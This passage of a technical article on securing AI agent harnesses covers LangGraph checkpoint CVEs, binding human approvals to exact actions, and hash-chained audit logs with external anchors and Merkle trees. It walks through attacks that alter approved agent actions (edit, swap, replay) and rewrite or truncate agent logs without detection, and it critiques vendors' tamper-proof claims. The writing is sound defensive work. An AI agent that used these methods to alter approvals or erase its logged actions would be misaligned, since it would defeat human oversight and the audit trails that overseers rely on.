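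Porat also found a way to exploit it without write access. The SQLite checkpointer copied part of a search filter straight into its database query, a flaw recorded as CVE-2025-67644. A crafted filter could add a fake checkpoint to the results, and LangGraph would load it like a real one. The attack worked only if a team hosted LangGraph itself, used that checkpointer and let outside users set the filter when requesting the state history. Porat reported the flaws on 19 November 2025, and LangChain, which maintains LangGraph, fixed the filter on 10 December.

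Checkpoints can also contain JSON, and OSV's *CVE-2026-48775* (2026) records that loading altered JSON checkpoints could lead to code execution. Version 4.1.1 of the checkpoint library fixes this. Porat had written on 11 June 2026, five days before the record was published, that loading JSON did not lead to code execution.

The maintainers treat fixing both loading flaws as a second line of defence. In the advisory for the msgpack flaw, GCVE's *GHSA-G48C-2WQR-H844* (2026), they argue that write access to checkpoints "already implies a serious incident" in most deployments. They knew of no attacks and no practical way to carry one out in existing deployments. GitLab's *CVE-2026-48775* (2026) contains the same assessment of the JSON flaw.

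That argument is fair for a database on a well-protected server. An intruder who can write to it can already corrupt every agent's state, and by March 2026 a fix for the filter had been available for three months. The argument is weaker for an SQLite file in a project folder, where a sandboxed tool may be able to write as part of its normal work. Running code with the harness's rights would give that tool much more access than the sandbox allows.

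Upgrading does not fully close the msgpack route, because by default the patched version still rebuilds types it doesn't recognise and only logs a warning. To block them, the operator must turn on strict mode by setting `LANGGRAPH_STRICT_MSGPACK` to `true`.

Strict mode doesn't protect the pending action either, because an altered amount is still a valid number. Kodathala and colleagues tested LangGraph 1.2.15, a later release, and found that when it resumes, it runs whatever arguments are in the saved state, even if the user approved different ones. Of the eight approval mechanisms they could measure across several frameworks, four let someone change the action after approval. A fifth, in Google's agent framework ADK, let anyone who could write to the session store do so.

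### A payment of 50 euros

The supplier's payment might look like this in a file called `pending.json`, just after the user has approved it:

```json
{"id": "p-118", "tool": "pay", "payee": "ACCT-7731",
 "amount": "50.00", "currency": "EUR", "status": "approved"}
```

Before the executor reads the file, an attacker changes `50.00` to `5000.00`. The executor finds that payment p-118 is approved and sends 5,000 euros. Because the user did approve p-118, the record now seems to show that they agreed to the larger amount.

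Adding a plain hash to the file doesn't stop an attacker who knows the hash is there. Suppose the harness computes $h = H(\text{payee}, \text{amount}, \text{currency})$ when the user approves and saves it as another field. Before paying, the executor recomputes the hash and checks it against the saved value. Since a hash needs no key, the attacker can calculate $h' = H(\text{payee}, 5000.00, \text{currency})$ and replace both the amount and the hash, and the check passes. The hash would still catch a disk error or a careless edit.

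European payment rules already address this problem for people. As Kodathala and colleagues explain, the code that authorises a remote payment must be linked to the amount and payee shown to the payer, and changing either invalidates the code. Approval binding applies the same idea to everything an agent's action depends on.

### Building the approval record

A separate approval service can create a record that the attacker can't forge. It runs under its own account and holds a key that the agent's account cannot read. For the payment, the record might contain the following:

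| Field | Contents | Attack it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Tool and parameters | Pay ACCT-7731 50.00 EUR | Changing the amount or payee |
| Program | Full path and hash of the payment program | Running another program under the same name |
| Script | Hash of any script the program runs | Rewriting the script after approval |
| Folder and environment | Folder path with links resolved, hash of the variables | Repointing a link or changing settings |
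| Agent and session | Names of both | Using the approval in another session |
| Expiry | Ten minutes after approval | Saving the approval for later |
| Single-use number | Long random value | Paying twice on one approval |

The service first writes the record in canonical form, a single fixed way of writing the same data. Otherwise, two programs could order the fields differently and compute different tags for the same payment. RFC 8785, a public specification, defines a canonical form for JSON. Kodathala and colleagues found that Microsoft's otherwise strong approval design formats decimal numbers the way Python does, so a checker written in another language could reject a valid approval. Storing the amount as text, as in the example, avoids this problem.

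If $r$ is the canonical record and $k$ the service's key, the service computes the tag $t = \mathrm{MAC}_k(r)$. The process then runs as follows:

1. The harness sends the proposed payment to the approval service.
2. The service resolves the names, computes the hashes and generates the prompt from the resulting record.
3. The user approves through a channel that the agent cannot use to answer.
4. The service adds the single-use number and expiry, computes the tag and gives the record and tag to the harness, which can keep them in an ordinary file.
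5. The executor checks the tag, session, expiry and hashes, marks the number as used and makes the payment from the record it has just checked.

The agent must not have access to the key. OpenClaw's macOS app authenticates approval messages with a secret token. According to OpenClaw's documentation, the token is stored in `exec-approvals.json` in the user's home directory, where a process running as that user can normally read it. The same file lists commands that may run without a prompt, so a process that can edit the file may not need to forge an approval.

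The channel in step 3 needs the same protection, because the service will authenticate a "yes" from anyone who can send one. Kodathala and colleagues have the user approve actions on a phone. In their experiments, the phone gave no measurable benefit over a trusted prompt on the agent's own computer, but they never attacked the computer's display. A local attacker with the user's rights might be able to attack it, so the phone is more useful here than the experiments suggest.

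The executor also needs its own user account and should be the only program with the bank login. Otherwise the attacker could skip the approval and pay directly, or replace the executor with one that doesn't check the tag.

### Running the bytes that the executor checked

As with a configuration file, the executor must use the copy it checked rather than reread the amount from `pending.json`. The gateway that Kodathala and colleagues built goes further by storing the whole call and running that stored copy. If the agent sends different arguments after approval, the gateway refuses to run anything.

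Scripts are harder to protect because an interpreter usually opens the file again by name. The executor can copy the script to a folder that only its own account can write to, hash the copy and run it. A script that uses other files in its original folder may behave differently in the new one, so the service should prepare the copy before approval and record hashes of those files too. If the service can't identify all of them, refusing the action is safer.

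Commey (2026) tested a broker, a program that carries out file operations for a coding agent, in *Names Are Not Objects*. An early version resolved a path and later opened it by name, so a background process could replace a folder with a link between the two steps. With the relevant protections removed, the swap worked in all ten trials. It never worked when the broker opened each folder on the path in turn and refused links, or when the sandbox stopped programs from starting background processes.

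### Testing the record against edit, swap and replay

If the attacker changes the amount in the record to `5000.00`, the tag no longer matches, and the attacker doesn't have the key needed to make a new one. Changing the status in `pending.json` also fails, because the executor accepts only a record with a valid tag.

If the attacker makes the edit before step 1, however, the service builds a valid record for 5,000 euros and shows the user that amount. If the user approves it, the executor will pay it. If payments of 50 euros need no approval, the attacker could also request a hundred of them, so the service should limit the total over a period as well as each payment.

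In a swap, the attacker rewrites the payment script but leaves the record unchanged. The hash of the executor's copy no longer matches the one in the record, so the executor stops. Reusing the tag from another approved payment also fails, because each tag covers one complete record. Commey's broker originally failed a swap test. A reviewer approved reading `cert.txt`, a link to a test certificate, and a script then repointed the link to a file of passwords. The approval still matched because it covered only the request. Commey fixed this by binding the approval to the file the link pointed to.

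In a replay, the attacker submits the valid record again, unchanged, to make a second payment of 50 euros. The tag, session and hashes all match, and the approval may still be valid. The executor can detect the replay only by checking the single-use number against a record of the numbers it has already used.

The list of used numbers must be stored where the agent's account can't write to it, so the approval service or the executor should keep it under a separate account, or on another machine if the attacker may have root. The list must also not be part of the agent's saved state. Otherwise an attacker can restore a copy of the state from before the payment, and the number will look unused. In five of the frameworks that Kodathala and colleagues tested, rolling back the saved state let an action run twice on one approval.

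The executor should save the number to disk before it contacts the bank. It should also check the number and mark it as used in one indivisible step, so that two copies of the executor can't both accept it. *Agenra* (2026), a design for authorising agents' tool calls, likewise uses up a permit before the call and doesn't return it if the tool fails. If the executor crashes after marking the number, the payment may never happen and the user has to approve it again, but marking the number after the payment would risk paying twice. When the bank's reply is lost, the operator should check whether the money went out before asking for a new approval.

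The executor can delete a used number once the approval has expired, as long as nobody can turn back the executor's clock. Restoring the list of used numbers from a backup would make any number used since that backup look unused. After a restore, the executor should reject every approval issued before the restore and ask users to approve any outstanding payments again.

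## Chaining log entries, and what a chain alone cannot show

Approval binding can stop an altered payment, but anyone who later wants to know what the agent did has to rely on its log. A single hash works less well for a log than for a settings file, because each new entry makes the recorded hash out of date. Hashing each entry separately avoids this, but an attacker can then delete an entry along with its hash, or swap two entries, and every remaining entry will still match its own hash.

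A hash chain deals with both problems by feeding each hash into the next one. If $e_i$ is the $i$-th entry in the log, its hash is

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, e_i).$$

The first entry has no predecessor, so the harness starts from a fixed public value $h_0$, often 64 zeros. It stores each hash next to its entry, usually with a copy of the previous hash. The latest hash is the head of the chain. Because $h_4$ depends on $h_3$, which depends on $h_2$ and so on, changing any entry changes the head. Someone with a trustworthy copy of the 32-byte head can therefore use it to check the whole log, and adding an entry takes only one more hash.

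### Turning an entry into bytes

Like an approval record, a log entry needs a canonical form, so that the harness and the verifier hash the same bytes. Different entries must also produce different bytes. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026), a design for authorising the actions of robots controlled by language models, requires that two different records never count as the same encoded object. If two records can have the same encoding, an attacker can replace one with the other without changing any hash.

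The documentation of LibreFang, an open-source system for running agents, contains an example of this flaw. Its hashing code joins the fields with no separators or lengths. Suppose an agent tries to open `/srv/report.txt` and the log records the outcome `denied`. The hash function receives `/srv/report.txtdenied`. An attacker can move the boundary so that the path field contains `/srv/report.txtdenied` and the outcome field is empty. This entry's hash and every later hash, including the head, stay the same. The log no longer shows that the harness refused the request, and comparing the head with a trustworthy copy won't reveal the edit.

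A separator between fields helps only if it can't occur inside one. SafeClaw is a program that allows or blocks agents' actions. Its *Hash-Chained Audit Logs for AI Agents* describes joining the fields with vertical bars, but the shell commands SafeClaw logs often contain that character. Writing each field's length in front of it removes the ambiguity, as does canonical JSON. For a text log, the harness can also hash the exact line it writes to disk, and the verifier then hashes that line before parsing it.

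Developers will eventually add a field, which changes the bytes being hashed. The Python logging library waxseal cites a production system that started hashing extra fields without recording which version of the format each row used. Every older row then failed verification, which looked like mass tampering. Each entry should therefore include its format version, and the hash should cover it. Chepuri and Srivastava also prefix the data with a fixed tag that identifies the kind of record, so that nobody can pass off a hash made for one purpose as one made for another.

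### Checking the chain

A verifier goes through the log from the beginning:

1. Set the expected hash to $h_0$ and the count to zero.
2. Read the next entry and check that its copy of the previous hash equals the expected hash.
3. Encode the entry, compute its hash from the expected hash, and compare the result with the hash stored beside the entry.
4. Make the computed hash the new expected hash, add one to the count, and return to step 2 until no entries remain.
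5. Compare the final hash and the count with copies kept somewhere else.

If someone edits an entry and leaves the hashes alone, step 3 fails at that entry. If they also update that entry's hash, step 2 fails at the next one. Deleting, inserting or reordering entries in the middle also breaks a link. A failure shows where the first mismatch is, but later entries may be false too.

Steps 1 to 4 use nothing except the log. Many tools stop there and report that the log is valid.

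### A chain worked by hand

A small example shows what the fifth step adds. Suppose an agent logs four payments of 10, 25, 40 and 5 euros, and the harness uses this toy function, which is simple enough to calculate by hand and completely insecure:

$$h_i = (7h_{i-1} + v_i) \bmod 101, \qquad h_0 = 1.$$

Here $v_i$ is the amount in entry $i$, and "mod 101" means the remainder after dividing by 101. The first hash is $7 \times 1 + 10 = 17$. The second is $7 \times 17 + 25 = 144$, which leaves 43. The third is $7 \times 43 + 40 = 341$, which leaves 38. The fourth is $7 \times 38 + 5 = 271$, which leaves 69 as the head.

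An attacker wants the third payment to look like 12 euros. If they change only the amount, the verifier computes $7 \times 43 + 12 = 313$, which leaves a remainder of 10. The log has 38 for that entry, so the check fails.

A more careful attacker performs a full rewrite, recomputing every hash from the changed entry onward. They store 10 as the third hash and $7 \times 10 + 5 = 75$ as the fourth, so every link matches. The attacker can instead truncate the log by deleting the last two entries. This takes no calculation because the remaining hashes, 17 and 43, are already correct.

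| Log | Amounts | Stored hashes | Steps 1 to 4 | Step 5, expecting four entries and head 69 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10, 25, 40, 5 | 17, 43, 38, 69 | Pass | Pass |
| One amount edited | 10, 25, 12, 5 | 17, 43, 38, 69 | Fail at entry 3 | Not reached |
| Full rewrite | 10, 25, 12, 5 | 17, 43, 10, 75 | Pass | Fail: head is 75 |
| Truncation | 10, 25 | 17, 43 | Pass | Fail: two entries, head 43 |

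Only someone who kept "four entries, head 69" can detect the full rewrite or the truncation. With the toy function, an attacker can defeat even that check by changing the third amount to 12 and the fourth to 100, because $7 \times 10 + 100 = 170$ leaves remainder 69 again. With SHA-256, finding replacement entries that produce the same head is infeasible.

Truncation is easy to overlook because a verifier can seem thorough and still miss it. *ADR-034* (2026), a design record for an audit log in the web publishing system TYPO3, describes a verifier that checked every hash and link and also looked for gaps in the row numbers. A single database command that deleted all rows after a certain number went undetected, because the verifier checked only the rows that remained.

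### Why local files cannot be enough

The same limit applies to any scheme that keeps everything where the attacker can write. Let $W$ be the full process, including encoding and hashing, that an honest harness uses to turn a series of events $E$ into files. A verifier that reads these files must accept $W(E)$ for every $E$ that could really happen, or it would raise false alarms. Suppose an attacker can write to every file the verifier reads and can compute everything the harness can. They can then replace the real files with $W(E')$, where $E'$ is another possible series of events. The verifier accepts the replacements because they are exactly the files it would have received if $E'$ had happened.

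A more elaborate structure, such as a tree of hashes or a second log that confirms the first, doesn't help if the attacker can rewrite it too. Signatures don't help either if the attacker can make new ones that the verifier will accept. Sasana, a logging tool that works with OpenClaw, signs each event with a key made for the session and puts the matching public key in the log. According to its documentation, "a complete rewrite under a fresh key verifies equally well".

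A running harness usually keeps the head in memory, so if someone rewrites the file during that time, the next entry will contain the old head and the chain will break there. This can expose an attacker confined to a folder. But a process running as the same user can stop the harness, rewrite the log and restart the harness, which will then read its head from the altered file.

Detection therefore needs a value that the attacker can't change or a key that the attacker doesn't have. The usual value is an anchor, a copy of the head and the entry count stored where the attacker can't change it. Other outside evidence can also expose tampering in the entries it covers. A bank statement showing a payment of 40 euros contradicts a log entry that records 12, even if all the hashes match.

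If the hash includes a secret key, an attacker without the key can't compute $W$ and so can't forge new entries. They can still truncate the log, because the harness wrote the remaining entries and their tags are still valid. A keyed chain, covered in the section on signing, therefore needs a trustworthy count or head.

*How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (1991), by Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta, is an early source of the linking idea, and its approach already relied on outsiders. Haber and Stornetta wanted to prove when a document had existed even if the time-stamping service was dishonest. They had in mind something like a laboratory notebook, whose numbered, sewn-in pages are hard to remove or add to without leaving a trace.

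In their scheme, a client sends the service a hash of a document. The service returns a signed certificate containing a sequence number, the time, the client's identity, the document's hash and details of the previous request. Those details include a hash that ties the certificate to earlier requests. When the next request arrives, the service tells the first client who made it. A sceptic can ask that next client for their certificate, which must contain the first document's hash, and can keep checking later clients' certificates in the same way.

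To backdate a document, the service would have to fit it into certificates that other people already hold. Haber and Stornetta conclude that the only possible fraud is a fake chain long enough to exhaust the most suspicious challenger. One disadvantage they list is that at least some clients have to keep their certificates. In a later abstract, *Cryptographically Secure Digital Time-Stamping to Support Trust Management*, they also make security depend on "the reliable availability of certain hash values". An agent log on a single machine has the links but no other clients, so if someone rewrites the whole log, nobody holds a certificate that contradicts the fake chain.

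### How BioFirewall describes its own log

Some developers acknowledge this limit. BioFirewall, a program that screens genome-editing plans, including those produced by AI agents, records its decisions in a hash-chained log. In *BioFirewall* (August 2026), Mahaboob Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson explain that the log and its verifier are under the same administrative control, so someone with that control can truncate the log, or rewrite it from any point and recompute the chain. They conclude that the chain detects accidental corruption and "unprivileged tampering" but not a privileged rewrite.

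They also explain that a verifier needs both a head and an entry count from outside because "every prefix of a valid chain is itself a valid chain". A prefix is the log up to some entry. Without outside information, a truncated log looks the same as one that was always that short. BioFirewall's verifier accepts an outside head and count, and the software has a hook for publishing the head, but the release doesn't run a store to receive it. An operator who installs BioFirewall and adds nothing therefore has no protection against a full rewrite.

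On a personal computer, an attacker who can write to the log can recompute an unkeyed chain, so a "privileged" attacker doesn't need administrator rights. *BioFirewall*'s threat model assumes that the attacker lacks this write access, but a process running as the same user as the harness normally has it.

### Testing OpenFang's claim

OpenFang, an open-source agent system whose security documentation closely resembles LibreFang's, makes stronger claims for its hash-chained log, which it keeps in a local SQLite database. OpenFang's *Defense in Depth* states that "Tampering with any entry breaks the chain" and that the absence of any API for deleting or changing entries "ensures forensic integrity". A longer OpenFang guide, *Merkle Hash-Chain Audit Trail*, hosted by an account other than the project's own, goes further, claiming that chaining makes it "impossible to modify past events without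 detection" and listing "No trusted third party required" as an advantage.

The attacker in the guide has access to the file system, so they can open the database directly without needing an API. The guide's verification code starts from 64 zeros, recomputes each hash and checks each link. If everything matches, it returns "valid" with the number of entries and the last hash. It uses no key and doesn't compare the entry count or the last hash with anything outside the database, so it stops at step 4.

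The guide's sample log has four entries: an agent starts, it runs a web search, the sandbox terminates an untrusted skill for exceeding its limits, and the agent receives permission to read files. Suppose an attacker deletes the last two entries to hide the incident with the skill. The code starts from the zeros, finds that both remaining entries match, and reports a valid chain of two. The attacker could also keep all four entries, change the third to record a harmless search, and recompute the last two hashes. The code would then report a valid chain of four. A longer log offers little extra protection, because a million entries take up about 500 MB by the guide's estimate, and an ordinary laptop can hash that in seconds.

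The claim is therefore false for the attacker that the guide describes. It holds for someone who edits a row without recomputing the hashes, and for a damaged disk. Even checking the log against an outside copy of the head wouldn't reveal that an attacker had renumbered the entries, because the hash leaves out each entry's ID number.

The guide also describes an export with a "verification proof", which contains the entries, the verdict "valid", the last hash and a field for a signature. The guide lists the signature as a future feature. Without it, an attacker can produce the same kind of export from a rewritten log, so the export gives an auditor no more evidence than the log itself. The verdict may also be out of date, since OpenFang caches the result of a full check for an hour by default.

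Each check already returns the entry count and the last hash, so an operator could fill this gap with little work by sending both to another machine. A later check would use the saved count to find the same entry and compare its hash with the saved one. But this means relying on something outside the machine, which the guide presents as unnecessary.

Both documents describe OpenFang as of April 2026. The release notes for version 0.6.9, released by May, list a new way for programs to append audit entries, so the project was still extending the log. Anyone relying on a later version should check whether its verifier accepts a chain head supplied from outside.

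LibreFang's *Security Policy* describes a partial fix. By May 2026, LibreFang also wrote the latest hash to a file outside the database, called `audit.anchor`, and verification failed if it differed from the latest hash in the database. This detects an attacker who can change only the database, for instance through a flaw in how a program builds its queries. But the file is in the same directory as the database by default, and the policy acknowledges that an attacker with full write access "can still corrupt both files in lockstep". It advises operators to copy the file to an append-only store they control.

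Rampart's *Audit Trail* makes almost the same claim as OpenFang's guide. It describes a local log of agents' tool calls that uses no external services and in which "no one can edit history without detection". The same two attacks apply unless somebody keeps the chain's head elsewhere.

### Gaps in SafeClaw's local log

SafeClaw's technical specification claims that any modification, insertion or deletion is "cryptographically detectable". SafeClaw's *Building Tamper-Proof Logs for AI Agents* is more careful at first. It says that verification does not catch complete replacement of the chain, and recommends recording the head independently. But it then says that a valid chain "proves that no entries were deleted", which is false because a chain stays valid when its last entries are removed.

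SafeClaw's log design makes some attacks easier than a full rewrite. Its developer, Authensor, described the design in February 2026 in *Designing Tamper-Proof Audit Logs for AI Agents*. Each line of the log contains the hash of the previous line but not its own. No hash in the file covers the last line, so an attacker can edit it without recomputing anything. A running copy of SafeClaw has the correct hash in memory, so its next entry would expose the edit, but after a restart it calculates the hash from the altered line.

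SafeClaw introduced chaining in version 0.6.0. To accept older logs, its verifier skips any entry that has no previous-hash field, and Authensor mentions no limit on where such entries may appear. An attacker could change an entry and remove that field from every entry after it. The verifier would skip those later entries and report no errors. It does report how many entries are chained, so a careful reader might notice the drop. A safer verifier would accept unchained entries only at the start of the log, and only up to a position recorded where the attacker can't change it. Without that recorded position, the attacker could remove the field from every entry in the log.

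When a log file gets long, SafeClaw renames it and starts a new file with a new chain. Authensor points out that each file can be verified on its own, but nothing in the new file refers to the old one. An attacker can therefore delete the old file, or replace it with a shorter version, and the new file still passes verification. The new chain should continue from the old head. In the toy example, a log that rotated after the second entry would start its new file from 43 rather than from 1, and the next payment of 40 euros would again give 38. An attacker who can write to both files could still recompute the whole chain, but an anchor for the newest head would cover the old file as well as the new one.

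The log never leaves the user's machine. Authensor says this keeps the user's history private and avoids depending on the network. These are good reasons not to upload the entries, but they don't rule out copying the head elsewhere. The head is a 32-byte hash that reveals almost nothing about the logged actions, and SafeClaw could send it whenever a connection is available.

If SafeClaw can't write an entry, for example because the disk is full, it ignores the error and continues. Authensor argues that losing an entry does less harm than blocking a legitimate action. That may be right for a developer's own assistant, but it lets an attacker who can fill the disk stop the logging without breaking the chain. When writing resumes, the next entry links to the last one that reached the disk, so the chain shows no gap. An anchor can't reveal the loss either, because it covers only entries that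 the harness wrote. If the harness numbered each action before trying to log it and included that number in the hash, a lost entry would at least leave a gap in the numbering once logging resumed.

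## Keeping the latest hash where the attacker cannot change it

Besides the head and the entry count, an anchor should contain the log's identity and the time. For a payments agent it might look like this:

```json
{"log": "payments-agent-7f3a", "entries": 300,
 "head": "9c41...e07b", "received": "2026-10-07T12:01:10Z"}
```

The anchor's entry count exposes truncation, as it did for the toy chain with head 69. Without the log's identity, an attacker could replace one agent's log with a copy of another's, and the head would still match an anchor in the same store. The timestamp should come from the store's clock, because an attacker with root can change the clock on the agent's machine. The timestamp shows that the first 300 entries existed by 12:01:10, and a long gap before the next anchor shows that anchoring stopped for a while.

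Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that list the certificates websites use to identify themselves, publishes the same four items. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling specify them in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (RFC 9162). Much of the system's design also applies to agents, because its logs run on servers that their readers may not trust.

### Where the anchor has to go

Where to keep the anchor depends on the attacker's access. If the attacker is a process confined to the project folder, any file outside that folder will do. If it runs as the same user, the anchor must be kept under a different account, for example by a small service that appends anchors to a file only it can write. If the attacker has root, the anchor must be on another machine. If the operator might rewrite the log, another organisation has to hold the anchor, because readers of an append-only log inside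 the operator's own systems still have to trust the operator (Brömme, *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, 2026).

Keeping anchors on a second machine doesn't protect them from an attacker with root on the agent's machine if that attacker can find a login there that can delete files on the second machine. The harness's login should only allow adding anchors.

The exchange then works as follows:

1. The harness sends the log's identity, the entry count and the head.
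2. The store checks that this sender may write to this log and that the count hasn't gone down. It adds the time and saves the anchor after the earlier ones.
3. The store signs the whole anchor and returns the signed copy as a receipt.
4. The harness keeps the receipt and, if possible, sends a copy to the auditor.
5. When someone later checks the log, the verifier fetches the anchors directly from the store. It recomputes the chain from the first entry, and at entry 300 it compares its result with the saved head.

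In step 5, the verifier must not get the anchors through the agent's machine, since an attacker there could substitute others. The receipt protects against a store that loses or deletes an anchor, because anyone who holds the receipt can prove that the store accepted the anchor.

Some logs issue a receipt before they add the entry. A Certificate Transparency log, for example, returns a signed promise to add the entry within a fixed period, called the maximum merge delay. The log may also hand out a signed head as old as that delay. Laurie and colleagues therefore calculate that a bad certificate can be in use for twice the delay before auditors can see it.

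### When the attacker anchors the rewritten log

Suppose the store keeps one row per agent and overwrites it with each new anchor. An attacker with the harness's rights can change entry 250, recompute the later hashes and send the new head using the harness's login, without breaking into the store. The store replaces the old head, and the rewritten log then passes every check. A cloud file that the agent's machine can overwrite has the same weakness, as does a Git branch that accepts forced pushes.

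The store therefore has to keep every earlier head, and the verifier has to check the log against all of them. Suppose the store holds anchors at 300 and 600 entries when the attacker rewrites entry 250. The attacker waits until the log has 900 entries and anchors the new head. The count has gone up as usual, and the heads alone don't show that the third anchor belongs to a different history. A verifier who checks only the latest anchor will accept the log, while one who checks all three will find the mismatch at entry 300.

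Somebody has to make that comparison. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009), Crosby and Wallach assume that the logger is untrusted. Each head it signs fixes a complete history, but two heads can fix conflicting histories. If the logger knows that nobody will audit a head, it can change the entries that head covers undetected. They conclude that every head needs some chance of being audited, though different auditors can check different heads.

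To check that one head of a hash chain extends another, an auditor needs every entry in between. To confirm a single event chosen at random from a log of 80 million events, the logger would have to send 40 million hashes on average. An agent that writes five entries a second produces 432,000 a day, and an outside auditor who receives them all also learns everything the agent did.

### Merkle trees

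A Merkle tree makes both checks short. The harness hashes each entry separately, then hashes the results in pairs, then hashes those in pairs, until one hash is left. This last hash is the root, which takes the place of the head in the anchor. With seven entries, the tree in RFC 9162 has this shape, though the labels here are different:

```
              root
            /      \
          S          T
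        /   \       /  \
       P     Q     R    L7
      / \   / \   / \
    L1  L2 L3 L4 L5  L6
```

Each leaf is $L_i = H(\texttt{0x00} \,\|\, e_i)$, where $\|$ means joining the bytes. Each node with children $x$ and $y$ is $N(x, y) = H(\texttt{0x01} \,\|\, x \,\|\, y)$, so $P = N(L_1, L_2)$ and the root is $N(S, T)$. The different first bytes prevent an attacker from passing off a pair of hashes as a log entry.

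An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log. Suppose a supplier wants to confirm that entry 3 records a payment of 40 euros. The harness sends the supplier the entry and three hashes, $L_4$, $P$ and $T$. The supplier computes $L_3$ from the entry, then $Q = N(L_3, L_4)$, $S = N(P, Q)$ and finally $N(S, T)$, which must equal the root in the anchor. The supplier has to get the root from the anchor store, because an attacker could build a valid proof for a false root.

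Doubling the log adds one level to the tree and one hash to the proof. Since $2^{20}$ is slightly more than a million, a proof for one entry among a million needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. In Crosby and Wallach's prototype, the proof for an event in the 80-million-event log took 3,100 bytes. The prototype added 1,750 events a second on one processor core, using 2009 hardware, which is fast enough for an agent.

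A consistency proof shows that a newer log begins with all the entries of an older one, in the same order. When the log had four entries, its root was $S$. To show that the seven-entry log extends it, the harness sends only $T$, and the checker confirms that $N(S, T)$ gives the new root. If the old log had three entries, the proof would be $L_3$, $L_4$, $P$ and $T$. The checker would first rebuild the old root as $N(P, L_3)$, then use all four hashes to rebuild the new one. For a million entries, the proof needs at most 21 hashes.

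The anchor store can therefore check at every submission that the new root extends the last one, and reject a rewritten log without reading its entries.

Inclusion proofs can leak a little information. The supplier in the example receives $L_4$, the hash of somebody else's payment. If they can guess everything in that entry except the amount, they can hash each possible amount until one matches. Adding a long random value to every entry prevents this. An inclusion proof also can't show that an entry is absent from the log. To confirm that the agent made no other payment to an account, an auditor normally needs the whole log.

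### One log, two histories

The discussion so far assumes that the anchor store is honest. A dishonest store can keep two histories, showing the customer a payment of 40 euros and the auditor a payment of 12 euros. Both readers receive signed heads and valid proofs because each history is consistent with its own earlier versions. They can detect this deception, called a split view, only by comparing heads with each other.

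Laurie and colleagues leave this problem open in RFC 9162. They write that clients could detect it by comparing the heads they receive, a technique called gossip, but the RFC doesn't define how clients would do this. Until such a mechanism exists, they say, anyone reading a log has to treat it as a trusted third party. Crosby and Wallach require clients to pass each signed head on to auditors as soon as they receive it, and assume that at least one auditor is honest.

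Witnesses make this comparison routine. A witness is an independent organisation that stores the last head it saw from a log. When the log has a new head, the witness asks for a consistency proof and adds its signature only if the proof is valid. Readers accept a head only if enough witnesses have signed it.

If there are $n$ witnesses and a head needs $k$ signatures, any two accepted heads share at least $2k - n$ witnesses. With five witnesses and three required signatures, a split view needs at least one witness to sign both histories. An honest witness would refuse, but one dishonest witness is enough. Requiring four signatures raises that to three dishonest witnesses, but the log can't produce acceptable heads if two witnesses are offline. The witnesses see only hashes, so they can't check whether the entries are true.

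### The exposure window

Even a perfect anchor covers only the entries written before it. Suppose the agent writes $r$ entries a second, the harness makes an anchor every $T$ seconds, and each anchor takes $d$ seconds to reach the store. Just before an anchor arrives, the latest one already there describes the log as it was $T + d$ seconds ago. The exposure window is therefore up to $r(T + d)$ entries. At 5 entries a second, with an anchor every 60 seconds and a delay of 10 seconds, that is up to $5 \times 70 = 350$ entries.

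An attacker can rewrite those 350 entries without contradicting any anchor in the store. If the delay comes from the network, the figure is closer to 300, because the attacker can't recall an anchor that has already left the agent's machine, but an anchor still queued on that machine can be replaced. The newest entries are also the ones the attacker most wants to change, because they may show how the break-in happened.

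| Interval | Most entries exposed | Anchors per day |
|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 350 | 1,440 |
| 10 seconds | 100 | 8,640 |
| 1 second | 55 | 86,400 |

Shortening the interval between anchors reduces the number of exposed entries, but those written during the delivery delay stay exposed. With a delay of 10 seconds, that is 50 entries, however often the harness sends an anchor.

For a few dangerous actions, such as payments, the harness can instead wait for a receipt before acting. It logs the planned payment, anchors that entry and gives the receipt to the executor, which will not pay without it. By the time the payment is made, an attacker can no longer remove the record of the plan without detection. The entry that records the result stays exposed until the next anchor. As with approvals, the executor must check the receipt under its own account.

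Waiting 10 seconds is acceptable for a bank transfer but not for each of a thousand file reads. Brömme recommends anchoring routine messages in batches but immediately anchoring events such as human approvals, privilege changes and data transfers.

The two methods also behave differently when the anchor service is down. With periodic anchors, the agent normally keeps working and the window of unanchored entries grows. At five entries a second, an hour's outage exposes 18,000 entries. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a system that anchors agents' logs to a blockchain and lets actions proceed despite the longer window. An attacker who can block the network could then cause an outage to gain more time for tampering. If payments need a receipt, the same attacker can stop payments but can't make a payment without an anchored record.

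A sensible compromise is to let routine work continue and hold high-risk actions. A person can authorise an urgent one if the authorisation is recorded on another machine. The anchor store should raise the alarm when an expected anchor doesn't arrive, because the attacker may control any alarm on the agent's machine. An idle agent should still send anchors on schedule. Certificate Transparency similarly requires a log with no new entries to periodically re-sign its old root with a new timestamp.

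### Choosing an anchor service

The simplest place to keep the latest hash is a second host that the agent's operator also runs. This is fast and private, and it protects the hash from an attacker with root on the agent's machine, but not from the operator.

The harness can get a trusted timestamp under RFC 3161, an internet standard, by sending a hash to a timestamp authority, which returns a signed token showing that the hash existed at that time. The authority doesn't compare the hash with earlier ones, so an attacker can get a valid token for a rewritten log, but it will have today's date. If the auditor expects one token per minute and last Tuesday's are missing, the attacker can't get replacements dated last Tuesday. The tokens should therefore be stored outside the agent's machine, and the hash should cover the log's identity and entry count as well as its head.

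A public transparency log keeps every head and lets anyone check that the log only grows. A blockchain does something similar without relying on one operator, because many computers keep copies of the same list of transactions. The table draws partly on a comparison by Bindschaedler and colleagues, and the prices in the last row are their projections.

| Service | Readers must trust | Typical delay | Cost | Who learns what |
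|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second host | Its administrator | Under a second | A small server | Nobody outside |
| RFC 3161 timestamp | The authority, and whoever keeps the tokens | About a second | Low | The authority sees a hash and when it arrived |
| Public transparency log | The log operator, or enough witnesses | Seconds, or up to the merge delay | Low | Anyone can see the hashes and their timing |
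| Blockchain | That the chain stays available and transactions stay final | Seconds to many minutes | About $0.002 to $7 per anchor | The same, permanently, under one account |

A hash hides the log's contents, but the timing of public anchors can show when an agent is active and how busy it is. Publishing anchors at fixed times hides most of this.

### Agent Flight Recorder

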